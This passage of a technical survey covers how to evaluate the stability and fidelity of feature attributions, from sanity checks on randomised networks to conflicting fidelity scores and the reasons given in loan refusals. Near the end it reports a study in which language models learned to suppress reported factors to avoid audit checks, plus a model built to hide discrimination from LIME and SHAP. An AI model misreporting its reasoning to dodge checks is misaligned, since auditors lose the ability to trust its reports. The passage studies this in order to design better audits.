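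In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Because retraining produces a different network, the new network's attributions can't explain the original network's decisions.

### Choosing the balance directly

SmoothGrad offers only indirect control over the balance between stability and fidelity, through the amount of noise. Tadesse and colleagues found that changing this setting can affect the two properties in unintuitive ways. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), instead asks the user to put a weight on each property and computes the attributions that minimise the weighted total. With only fidelity and stability, the total is

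w_F × (squared distance from each attribution to the network's gradient) + w_S × (squared distance between attributions of similar inputs)

The running example's gradient is (1, 1) at (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 0) at (0.5, 0.45), on the other side of the kink. Applied to these two inputs with w_F = 1 and w_S = 0, POE returns the gradients unchanged. If w_F stays at 1 and w_S is 0.5, it returns (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25), and as w_S grows without limit, both attributions approach (0.5, 0.5). The first attribution at w_S = 0.5 is almost the same as SmoothGrad's with noise of 0.1, but with POE the user explicitly chooses how much fidelity to trade for stability.

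Each attribution depends on its neighbours' attributions, which depend on their own neighbours, so an attribution can't be optimised alone. When all the inputs are known in advance, POE optimises their attributions together. When requests arrive one at a time, it uses Gaussian process regression, which treats the gradients at sampled inputs as noisy readings of an underlying attribution function and finds the most probable function. This keeps the attributions for different requests consistent.

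POE can also reward *smoothness*, meaning similar values for related features such as neighbouring pixels, and *low complexity*, meaning small attributions overall. Tadesse and colleagues say that all four properties conflict unless the network is linear. Linearity removes the conflict between fidelity and stability, because the gradient is then the same everywhere, but it doesn't remove the other conflicts. The gradient of the earlier investment model, (1.05, 10), is faithful and perfectly stable, but its entries are very different and neither is zero.

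The balance is optimal only for the chosen definitions. In the formula above, fidelity means closeness to the gradient, so adding stability can never improve fidelity, and POE will always show a trade-off on a network that isn't linear. A user concerned with removals would need a different fidelity term. When all the inputs are known in advance, POE allows one alternative, which measures how closely the attribution multiplied by the input matches the network's output.

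Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which people audited models better with faithful attributions and answered "what if" questions better with stable ones. That fits the running example, where the smoothed attribution was the better guide to large decreases.

### What a guarantee of stability adds

Günther and colleagues give stability a value of its own, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as something to trade against fidelity. They call an explanation *informative* if it restricts a set of candidate networks so that the set has less capacity to fit random labels. The candidates come from the class of functions the user already knows the network belongs to.

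For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between -1 and 1, the gradient at one input is not informative. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose any finite set of random test points and labels, and take a candidate function that fits them as well as possible and gives the known output at the input.
2. Bend this function within a tiny region around the input, so that its gradient there equals the reported one.
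3. Make the region small enough to contain none of the test points. The function still fits them equally well, so knowing the gradient has not reduced the candidates' capacity.

If there is a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, the reported gradient constrains the output at nearby points. Limiting the gradient's size doesn't help, because a function with moderate slopes can still bend sharply in a tiny region.

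If no such limit holds for the whole network, a guarantee about one neighbourhood can take its place. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *locally stable* if it comes with a radius r and a rate δ such that the explanations of any two inputs within r of the original differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that, for any differentiable function with a limit on its slope, the gradient is informative when it comes with this guarantee, but not on its own.

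In the running example, the gradient is (1, 1) throughout a disc of radius 0.07 around (0.6, 0.5). A user who knows only the gradient at (0.6, 0.5) can't determine the network's output at (0.55, 0.5). Knowing that the gradient is constant within the disc lets the user calculate that output, which is exactly 0.05.

The guarantee has to describe the network's own gradient, so the stability of an average such as SmoothGrad's doesn't count. Fidelity alone isn't enough either. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the network's output, which is accurate but adds nothing.

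Their result depends on several assumptions, most importantly about what the user already knows. The negative theorem allows the network to be any differentiable function, including ones with sharp bends that training might never produce. If the user knows that the network is smoother than that, the gradient can be informative without a separate guarantee. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have produced accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly. The theorem doesn't establish how closely ordinary trained networks resemble the functions in the proof, which is an empirical question.

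The definition also only separates informative guarantees from uninformative ones. A guarantee with r = 0.001 and δ = 1,000 counts as informative, even though the gradient can change by 1 between the centre of the ball and its edge. Günther and colleagues say that future work should measure *how much* information an explanation provides. Without such a measure, users can't determine from the theorem which values of r and δ are good enough.

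Some critics would object to the goal, because an attribution is supposed to explain one decision, not describe the rest of the network. Günther and colleagues reply that explainers already probe the network at other inputs, so their results should be informative about its behaviour there. This reply is convincing when people use an attribution to decide what to change or to predict similar cases, but less so when someone reads a Shapley attribution only as a division of one output. The local stability theorem also applies only to gradients, so it doesn't establish that a stable SHAP attribution would be informative.

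The guarantee is also hard to obtain. It covers every pair of inputs in the ball, whereas the local Lipschitz estimate compares neighbours only with the original input, so a low estimate is evidence of local stability but doesn't guarantee it. In a ReLU network, the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant δ if the ball includes a kink where the slope changes. The ball's radius r therefore has to be smaller than the distance to the nearest kink, which may be extremely small in a network with millions of units.

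## Testing the scores themselves

Guarantees for a whole neighbourhood are hard to obtain, so in practice people compare attributions by the scores they can compute. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper suggests better evaluation scores as one remedy. That works only if the scores can be trusted, and nobody has a set of correct attributions to check them against, so researchers test the scores on cases where the right verdict is fairly clear.

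### Attributions known to be worthless

The easiest check is to score an attribution that ignores the network. An explainer that returns the same vector for every input has a local Lipschitz estimate and a max-sensitivity of 0, an astuteness of 1 for every λ, and complete top-k overlap. Ranking thickness grows with the gap between the entries, so a constant attribution such as (1000, 0) could score higher than any real explainer. Normalised astuteness is undefined because its formula divides by the λ at which astuteness reaches 1, which is 0 here.

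Yeh and colleagues raised this objection to their own measure, max-sensitivity. They therefore saw no point in minimising it alone and asked how far they could lower it without increasing infidelity.

Infidelity does catch constants, but not at every input. In the running example, the constant (1, 1) equals the gradient at (0.6, 0.5), so it perfectly predicts the effect of lowering one feature by 0.05. Averaging over the unit square exposes it:

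| Attribution | Max-sensitivity at (0.6, 0.5), radius 0.1 | Mean infidelity on the unit square, lowering one feature by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.41 | 0.00004 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.0006 |
| Always (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0012 |
| Always (1, 1) | 0 | 0.0013 |

A score can be sound even if it ranks a worthless attribution above a real one. For example, an all-zeros attribution beats the gradient on removals at (0.6, 0.5) because the gradient predicts the effects of removals badly.

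Scores for stability across repeated runs have the same weakness as max-sensitivity. Conti and colleagues, whose k-stability counts how many top ranks stay separate when an explainer runs many times on one input, point out that k can reach its maximum for a completely unfaithful explainer if its attributions settle on arbitrary but distinct constants. An explainer that always returned (0.9, 0.1) would therefore get the highest possible k on every network with two inputs. A faithful explainer, however, gets a low k if the true importances are close together. In the running example the exact Shapley values are equal, so a version of SHAP that estimates them from random orderings can't separate them and would score below the explainer that always returns (0.9, 0.1).

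Conti and colleagues' experiments included an explainer that assigned importance at random, which k-stability handled well. With a random forest as the model, the random explainer's k was never higher than that of LIME, SHAP or DiCE, which derives importance from altered inputs that change the prediction. The comparison also showed that DiCE was weak on a customer churn dataset, where its k was identical to the random explainer's for 96% of inputs. Although k-stability rejects random attributions, it does not reject constant ones, which test for a different fault.

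For images, an edge detector provides a harder test than a constant. It marks the sharp transitions in a picture without using any network, but its output varies with the input and often outlines the object, so someone judging by eye could easily accept it as an explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that this output looked strikingly like some saliency maps.

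### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues turned this worry into a test of explainers. If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In the main version, they re-initialised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared each new attribution with the original. In another version, they re-initialised only one layer. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

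Randomising the network's layers substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was random. Another test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and the network did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation maps did change in this test, but they still gave positive values to most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could have taken them for sensible explanations.

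For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed attribution map and the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. When they took absolute values first, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. They traced this to the multiplication by the input, which adds the image's structure to the map whatever the gradient is.

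The running example shows how signs affect the ranking. Suppose that random weights turn the network into max(0, 1 - 2 × x1 + x2). At (0.6, 0.5), gradient times input changes from (0.6, 0.5) to (-1.2, 0.5), so x1 drops from first place to last if the attributions are ranked with their signs but stays first if they are ranked by absolute value.

Yeh and colleagues measured the same effect on a ResNet50 after randomising only its final layer:

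| Rank correlation with the original attribution | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Attribution optimised for infidelity | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the signs are kept, every explainer passes. The right-hand column applies to a user who looks only at which pixels are bright, as in a typical saliency map, and there most of the map stays the same. Yeh and colleagues take the 0.28 in the last row as support for the idea that an attribution with low infidelity is faithful to the network. Noise may explain part of this low correlation, because they estimated that attribution from random perturbations, and random error lowers any correlation, even between two maps that ought to match.

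### What a changed attribution proves

Pure noise does extremely well on the randomisation test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, demonstrate. One common measure of visual similarity, SSIM, compares matching patches of two maps and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of zero. If both variances are 0.1 and C is 0.001, the factor is 0.005, which looks like an excellent result for an explainer that contains no information. The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success may come from this.

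Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can't separate the effect of random weights from the noise in an attribution. A simple, useful control would be to measure, before randomising the weights, how similar the maps are for two almost identical inputs. If those maps already differ greatly, low similarity after randomisation isn't evidence that the explainer is sensitive to the weights.

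A faithful attribution can also stay the same after someone randomises a network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so its attribution should be near zero before and after. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16 image network and computed new attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left a lake and the grass blank. In a ResNet34, skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

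This defence works best for partial randomisation. It is less help to guided backpropagation, whose maps survived the re-initialisation of every layer.

Guided backpropagation does much better when the test alters the image instead of the network. Binder and colleagues replaced regions of photographs with blurred copies and tracked the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those three on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues see this as evidence that randomisation ranks explainers badly. But the blurring test could be partly at fault, since blurring the edges in a photograph is likely to impair any classifier, and a map that only traces edges could then score well. Scoring an edge detector on the same test would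 help decide between these explanations.

The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, so both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test. In an ordinary photograph, a single object often dominates, so maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because both follow that object's outline.

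An attribution that never changes on any task can't be describing what the network learned, but how much attributions change is a poor basis for ranking explainers.

### Fidelity scores on a degraded network

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) tested whether a fidelity score changes when the network gets worse. They used faithfulness correlation, which removes random subsets of features, and set each subset to 15% of the image. They degraded ResNet50s trained on 50 ImageNet classes, either by adding noise to the weights in 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers or by training on data with the same shares of wrong labels. The average score over 10,000 test images barely changed, even with strong degradation.

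Whether this is a defect depends on what fidelity is for. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a fidelity score is meant to check that an attribution reflects the network's strategies, good or bad. The randomised version of the running example, max(0, 1 - 2 × x1 + x2), has the gradient (-2, 1) at (0.6, 0.5). The gradient's infidelity for lowering one feature by 0.05 is 0, the same as for the original network. This score is correct because the gradient describes the useless network as accurately as it described the original.

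A fidelity score *should* respond if the network changes and the attribution doesn't. Infidelity passes this check, because the original gradient of (1, 1) has an infidelity of 0.011 on the randomised network, which is worse than the 0.006 for all zeros. Fel and colleagues' experiment didn't include this check, because they computed the attributions from the degraded networks.

Some fidelity scores may still get worse on a random network for reasons unrelated to the explainer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients and raises infidelity. A less smooth function is harder to describe with any single vector.

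Fel and colleagues proposed two scores that do respond to the network's quality. They divided the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For one image, they compared the attribution from a network that hadn't trained on it with those from networks that had. The distance between two attributions is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. *Mean generalisability* is

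MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance)

over cases where both networks classify the image correctly. *Relative consistency*, or ReCo, measures how well a distance threshold separates those cases from ones where only one network is right. Both scores fell as Fel and colleagues degraded the networks.

An edge detector would get a perfect MeGe of 1, even for badly degraded networks, because it returns the same map whichever network it is supposed to explain, so the mean distance is 0. Fel and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, where the shared input raises MeGe. ReCo would give the edge detector a low score, because the detector's maps are no further apart when the networks disagree than when they agree.

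### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it didn't correct for the large number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Feature attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible explanations of untrained, random networks. In the paper's demonstration, some internal activations of a randomly initialised language model correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

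Its remedy is to repeat the analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare their results with the trained network's. If the trained network's result beats those of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some alternatives to a fully random network, such as re-initialising one block or shuffling the labels, take less compute, and none of these requires retraining if the explainer works on a finished network.

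An attribution can be perfectly faithful to a random network, so a good fidelity score may be equally high for the trained network and all 20 copies. Comparing them shows whether a result depends on training, but most users want to know whether the score depends on the attribution. To test that, one can keep the network and shuffle the attribution's entries. If the real attribution scores no better than its shuffled versions, either it contains no useful information about the network or the score can't detect any.

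### Reliability and agreement

Testing against worthless attributions can show that a score is bad, but a score that passes may still be too erratic to use. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) distinguishes two concepts. *Reliability* is the consistency of a test's results, and *validity* is the extent to which the test measures what it is meant to. A valid test has to be reliable, but a reliable one may not be valid. Researchers have measured reliability in three ways:

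| Kind of reliability | High when |
|---|---|
| Inter-rater | different images rank the explainers in the same order |
| Inter-method | images that score well with one explainer also score well with others |
| Internal consistency | different scores agree about the same explainer's attributions |

Inter-rater reliability matters most for choosing an explainer. If explainer A has a better average score than explainer B but scores better on only 52 of 100 images, the average is little help in choosing between them for the next image.

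A score can have high inter-method reliability even if it can't distinguish a good attribution from a random one. In the running example, both possible rankings have the same deletion area at every input in the unit square, so any two explainers get identical deletion scores and inter-method reliability is perfect.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) measured inter-method reliability and internal consistency with rank correlations. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the 2019 tests showed that the scores don't all measure the same notion of fidelity. Fel and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper for the scores' high variance and sensitivity to the baseline. Some disagreement is legitimate because the scores measure different things, but anyone who reports a single score as "the" fidelity of an explainer is hiding the fact that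 they chose one measure among several.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a more direct test. The *diagnosticity* of a score is the probability that it puts two attributions in the right order:

D = P( u scores better than v ), given that u is more faithful than v

Applying this definition requires pairs of attributions in which the more faithful one is known. The paper pairs each explainer's attributions with random ones, assuming that the random one is almost certainly less faithful. It proves that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate of D is off by less than ε.

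*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in language tasks. It also tested "soft" versions of both metrics, which use the attribution's values instead of only deleting or keeping whole words.

| Average diagnosticity | Standard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, normalised | 0.394 | 0.529 |
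| Sufficiency, normalised | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but only one of these averages is above the 0.5 that a coin toss would get. Ties may be partly responsible, because they don't count as correct orders. In the running example, naming x1 and naming x2 give the same comprehensiveness, so its diagnosticity there would be 0. The averages don't show whether a score often ties, which makes it less sensitive, or favours random attributions, which makes it misleading. Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between explainers, so a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

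Even high diagnosticity would be only modest evidence that a score is useful, because telling LIME from random numbers is much easier than telling LIME from SHAP, and users usually need the second comparison. The 2023 paper found that its scores gave different rankings of the explainers.

The more recent *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the earlier linear network with three inputs, for example, (300, 2, 1) beats (1, 2, 3) on comprehensiveness but has far worse infidelity. Using more images or more perturbations would not make these two scores agree.

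### Networks whose reasoning is known

Random attributions provide only easy comparisons. For harder ones, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. A linear model seems ideal because its weights are visible. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) defines *ground-truth fidelity* as the share of an attribution's top k features that are also in the top k of a known list of importances. Deep networks have no such list, so the paper uses a prediction gap for them.

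Even a linear model's list of top features depends on the features' units. For the earlier network x1 + 2 × x2 at (3, 1), the weights and SHAP rank the features in opposite orders. Exact SHAP values would therefore get a ground-truth fidelity of 0 against the weights at k = 1, although they contain no error.

Knowing a network's formula doesn't determine a unique attribution either, as the running example shows. But the explainers give the same attribution to features that the network ignores. For max(0, x1 - 0.5), all seven give x2 exactly 0 if they use a fixed baseline and enough samples. Ground truth is therefore most reliable when a network uses one part of the input and ignores the rest.

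The pictures with a digit and a shape follow this principle, as do Yeh and colleagues' pictures of a bird or frog with a caption. Networks trained on such pictures can test a score as well as an explainer. A tester can draw one map by hand that covers only the digit, and another of equal area that covers only the shape. The digit map should get the higher fidelity score for the network that names digits, and the shape map should get the higher score for the other network. Maps that divide the credit 80 to 20 or 60 to 40 between the digit and the shape would show how small a difference the score can detect.

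*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing language models. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation based on her album sales would be unfaithful even though it sounds relevant. Editing the stored facts gives researchers independent evidence about which explanation matches the model's reasoning, provided the edit changed what they intended and little else.

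Knowing how the data were generated is weaker evidence than knowing how the network works. Conti and colleagues generated 2,000 records from features with known coefficients and trained a random forest on the resulting labels. When they narrowed the coefficients' range from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1, LIME's k-stability fell, as it should. But the coefficients describe the process that produced the labels, and the forest may predict those labels with a different mix of features. The experiment supports k-stability as a measure of how well separated the importances are, but it does not show that LIME ranked the forest's features correctly.

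Results from constructed cases may not carry over to large networks. A footnote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* describes an attempt to create ground-truth maps from rule-generated images like those used to test human visual reasoning. The approach worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't indicate how the scores would behave on more complex models and datasets. This is probably because a constructed task has a single decisive cue, while a large network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce its output. Failing a constructed task therefore reveals a clear defect in a score, but passing shows only that the score works where the answer is simple.

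### When a reliable score measures the wrong thing

Suppose the engineer with the X-ray network chooses infidelity under faint noise across the whole image. This score could give constant attributions poor scores, get worse when someone swaps the network, rank explainers the same way on every batch of X-rays, and identify the decisive region in a constructed task. The engineer still couldn't use it to learn what happens when the hospital's printed marker is missing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes the general point that measuring a requirement consistently doesn't establish that it is the right requirement.

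*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a further problem that statisticians call *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. In the running example, SHAP's attribution and the absurd (5, -4.9) both get perfect infidelity scores when the perturbation removes both features. Neither repeating the test nor comparing the network with random copies can separate them. Removing one feature at a time does separate them, but it also favours occlusion over SHAP, so the choice of perturbation also determines which of these two defensible attributions scores better.

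## Choosing scores for a given use and reporting them

Choosing between SHAP and occlusion in such a case requires deciding how readers will interpret the attribution. In the running example, SHAP gives x1 an attribution of 0.05. One reader might take this to mean that the output would fall by 0.05 without x1, which is false, because it would fall by 0.1. Another might read it as giving x1 half the credit for an output of 0.1, which is a reasonable division. A third might conclude only that x1 is one of the important features, which is true.

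### What each fidelity score assumes

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega offer a way to make this decision explicit. They rewrite eight fidelity scores in a common form with three parts:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the network.
- The *assessment* defines which response from the network counts in the explanation's favour.
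- The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them.

For infidelity, the comparisons come from the perturbation distribution, the assessment is the negated squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, so that higher is better, and the aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, with the input stripped of the named features, and a larger drop scores higher. Each rewritten score must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The form covers only scores that test a fixed network on altered inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the network.

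The eight scores fall into three groups:

| Group | What the explanation claims | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's values predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Changing the named features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, PGI, area over the perturbation curve (a relative of deletion) |
| Retained support | The named features are enough, or the others make no difference | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

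Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the scores all define accuracy as agreement with the network's outputs but test different claims. Averaging them therefore gives a number that tests none of those claims, although it would reduce the error if the scores were imperfect measurements of the same claim. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse scores and reporting where they disagree, which is good advice as long as readers also learn which claim each score tests. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation would reject all eight scores, since they measure only agreement with its outputs.

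### One network on which three scores disagree

The same paper's proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other uses a network with four features, each either on or off. The input has all four on, and these are the outputs that matter:

| Features switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
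| All except 4 | 19 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 7 |
| Only 1 and 4 | 5 |
| Only 3 and 4 | 6 |

Infidelity switches off one feature at a time, and the other two scores use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
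| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A lists the exact drop in output from switching off each feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. Attribution C has the best comprehensiveness, because switching off features 3 and 4 together lowers the output from 20 to 1. Each attribution is best on one score, and any two of the scores rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders.

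The proof uses an artificial network, so it shows that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common. They come from interactions between features. Switching off feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2, and switching off feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19. If the output were a sum of the features' separate contributions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would always agree, because both would depend only on the total contribution of the named features. Infidelity could still disagree with them, because it also depends on the sizes of the attributions.

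### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons when a complex model makes the decision. The model's score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a higher score is worse. The procedure groups related features into factors that the refusal letter can name, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors using the Shapley value. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

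Shanklin and colleagues test the procedure on a hypothetical applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and a large number of credit inquiries adds 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. A letter with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

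Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the cut-off for approval, correcting utilisation alone would get the loan approved, but correcting delinquency alone would not. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

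Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has its own problem. It would put history and utilisation first, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because correcting the first already removes the whole joint effect. Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency for three possible letters, with the reference profile as the baseline, shows how the choice of score decides the outcome:

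| Reasons in the letter | Average Shapley share | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The third letter scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting both of its factors would improve the applicant's score the most. The Shapley letter scores best on sufficiency, because delinquency and inquiries by themselves account for more of the bad score than any other pair.

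Shanklin and colleagues see a case for the Shapley letter, since dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but also a case against it, because these letters are supposed to help people correct errors and improve their applications. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history on this purpose, which says that people should benefit from learning, for example, that the lender refused them because they had recently changed jobs. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that single corrections should decide the reasons. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad and an applicant has both, correcting one alone changes nothing, so a ranking by single corrections would score both factors at zero.

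### What the US rule settles

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile". This is a fidelity requirement, because giving a plausible reason that the model didn't use would violate it.

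The CFPB stated in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that this left the underlying duty in place, as did a 2026 revision of the regulation.

The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule also doesn't require a particular method of selecting reasons. It gives two examples of acceptable methods, which name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either people who just passed or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

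Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. In the hypothetical case, history and utilisation matter only in combination, so the examples don't determine which of them is a principal reason.

The rule gives more guidance on the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone close to the pass mark, because the letter should explain why this applicant failed to qualify. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. If an applicant's income is typical of people who just pass, a comparison with that profile would still attribute part of the rejection to income. The first of the CFPB's examples supports the argument, but the second doesn't, since it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. A baseline near the pass mark is therefore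 sensible but not legally required.

### Debugging, giving reasons and auditing

The scores recommended below differ by use. The recommendations follow from each score's strengths and weaknesses, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Use | Fidelity scores | Perturbations | Stability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a network | Infidelity, comprehensiveness | Replace whole suspected regions with realistic content | Variation between runs; max-sensitivity beside the change in output |
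| Giving a person reasons | Comprehensiveness, with the direction of the change | Move factors to the values of people who just qualified | Top-k overlap between similar people with the same decision; variation between runs |
| Auditing | Infidelity, PGU | Chosen by the auditor from realistic cases, including features the explanation omits | Max-sensitivity with a thorough search; astuteness over the population |

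For debugging, the perturbation should match the suspected fault. An engineer who wonders whether an X-ray network relies on the hospital's printed marker should replace the marker with ordinary background and check whether the attribution predicted the change in output. The engineer shouldn't aim for low max-sensitivity, because the network's use of the marker may itself be unstable. Stability scores can still help find noise. If the attribution changes between runs on the same X-ray, the explainer needs more samples.

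A person who receives reasons for a refusal will probably read them as things to correct. Comprehensiveness fits this reading if it replaces the applicant's values with achievable ones and records whether the prediction rises or falls. PGI doesn't fit it, because it counts a change in either direction. Adding noise to a very good income could change the prediction a lot, so PGI might give a high score to a letter that named income, even though income had helped the applicant. For stability, two nearly identical applicants who are both refused should usually get the same reasons, and so should one applicant who asks twice. Top-k overlap measures this directly if k is the number of reasons in the letter.

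An auditor has to consider that whoever supplies the explanation may want to hide something. Comprehensiveness, deletion and PGI use the explanation to decide which features to change, so they never single out a feature that the explanation omits. Infidelity uses perturbations that the auditor can fix in advance, and PGU changes the features that the explanation ranks low.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem with language models that report which factors influenced their answers. When the chance of checking a factor was proportional to its reported weight, models learned to suppress factors, because a factor reported as zero was never checked. Models reported truthfully again when checks were chosen independently of the report, or when every factor had at least a 10% chance of being checked. The checks also took little compute, since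 five perturbations per factor gave estimates very close to those from ten.

The auditor's perturbations should resemble real cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer trains a model to discriminate when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The attributions then look harmless, and a fidelity score computed on similar artificial inputs could also be high.

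### What to report

Readers can interpret a stability or fidelity score only if they know how the evaluator computed it. A report should include at least nine items:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer settings | Number of samples or steps, bandwidth, random seeds | Too few samples can look like instability |
| Attribution units | Rate or contribution, and any rescaling | Dividing an attribution by ten makes its max-sensitivity ten times lower |
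| Radius | Size of the neighbourhood and scale of the inputs | In the running example, the gradient's local Lipschitz estimate is 0 at radius 0.05 and 20 at 0.1 |
| Norm | Box, ball or other shape | A box reaches much further at its corners |
| Search budget | Number of neighbours and how the search chose them | A short search misses the worst neighbour |
| Perturbation distribution | Which features change together, by how much and how often | It can decide which explainer wins |
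| Baseline | The value that replaces a removed feature | A different baseline can move all the credit to one feature |
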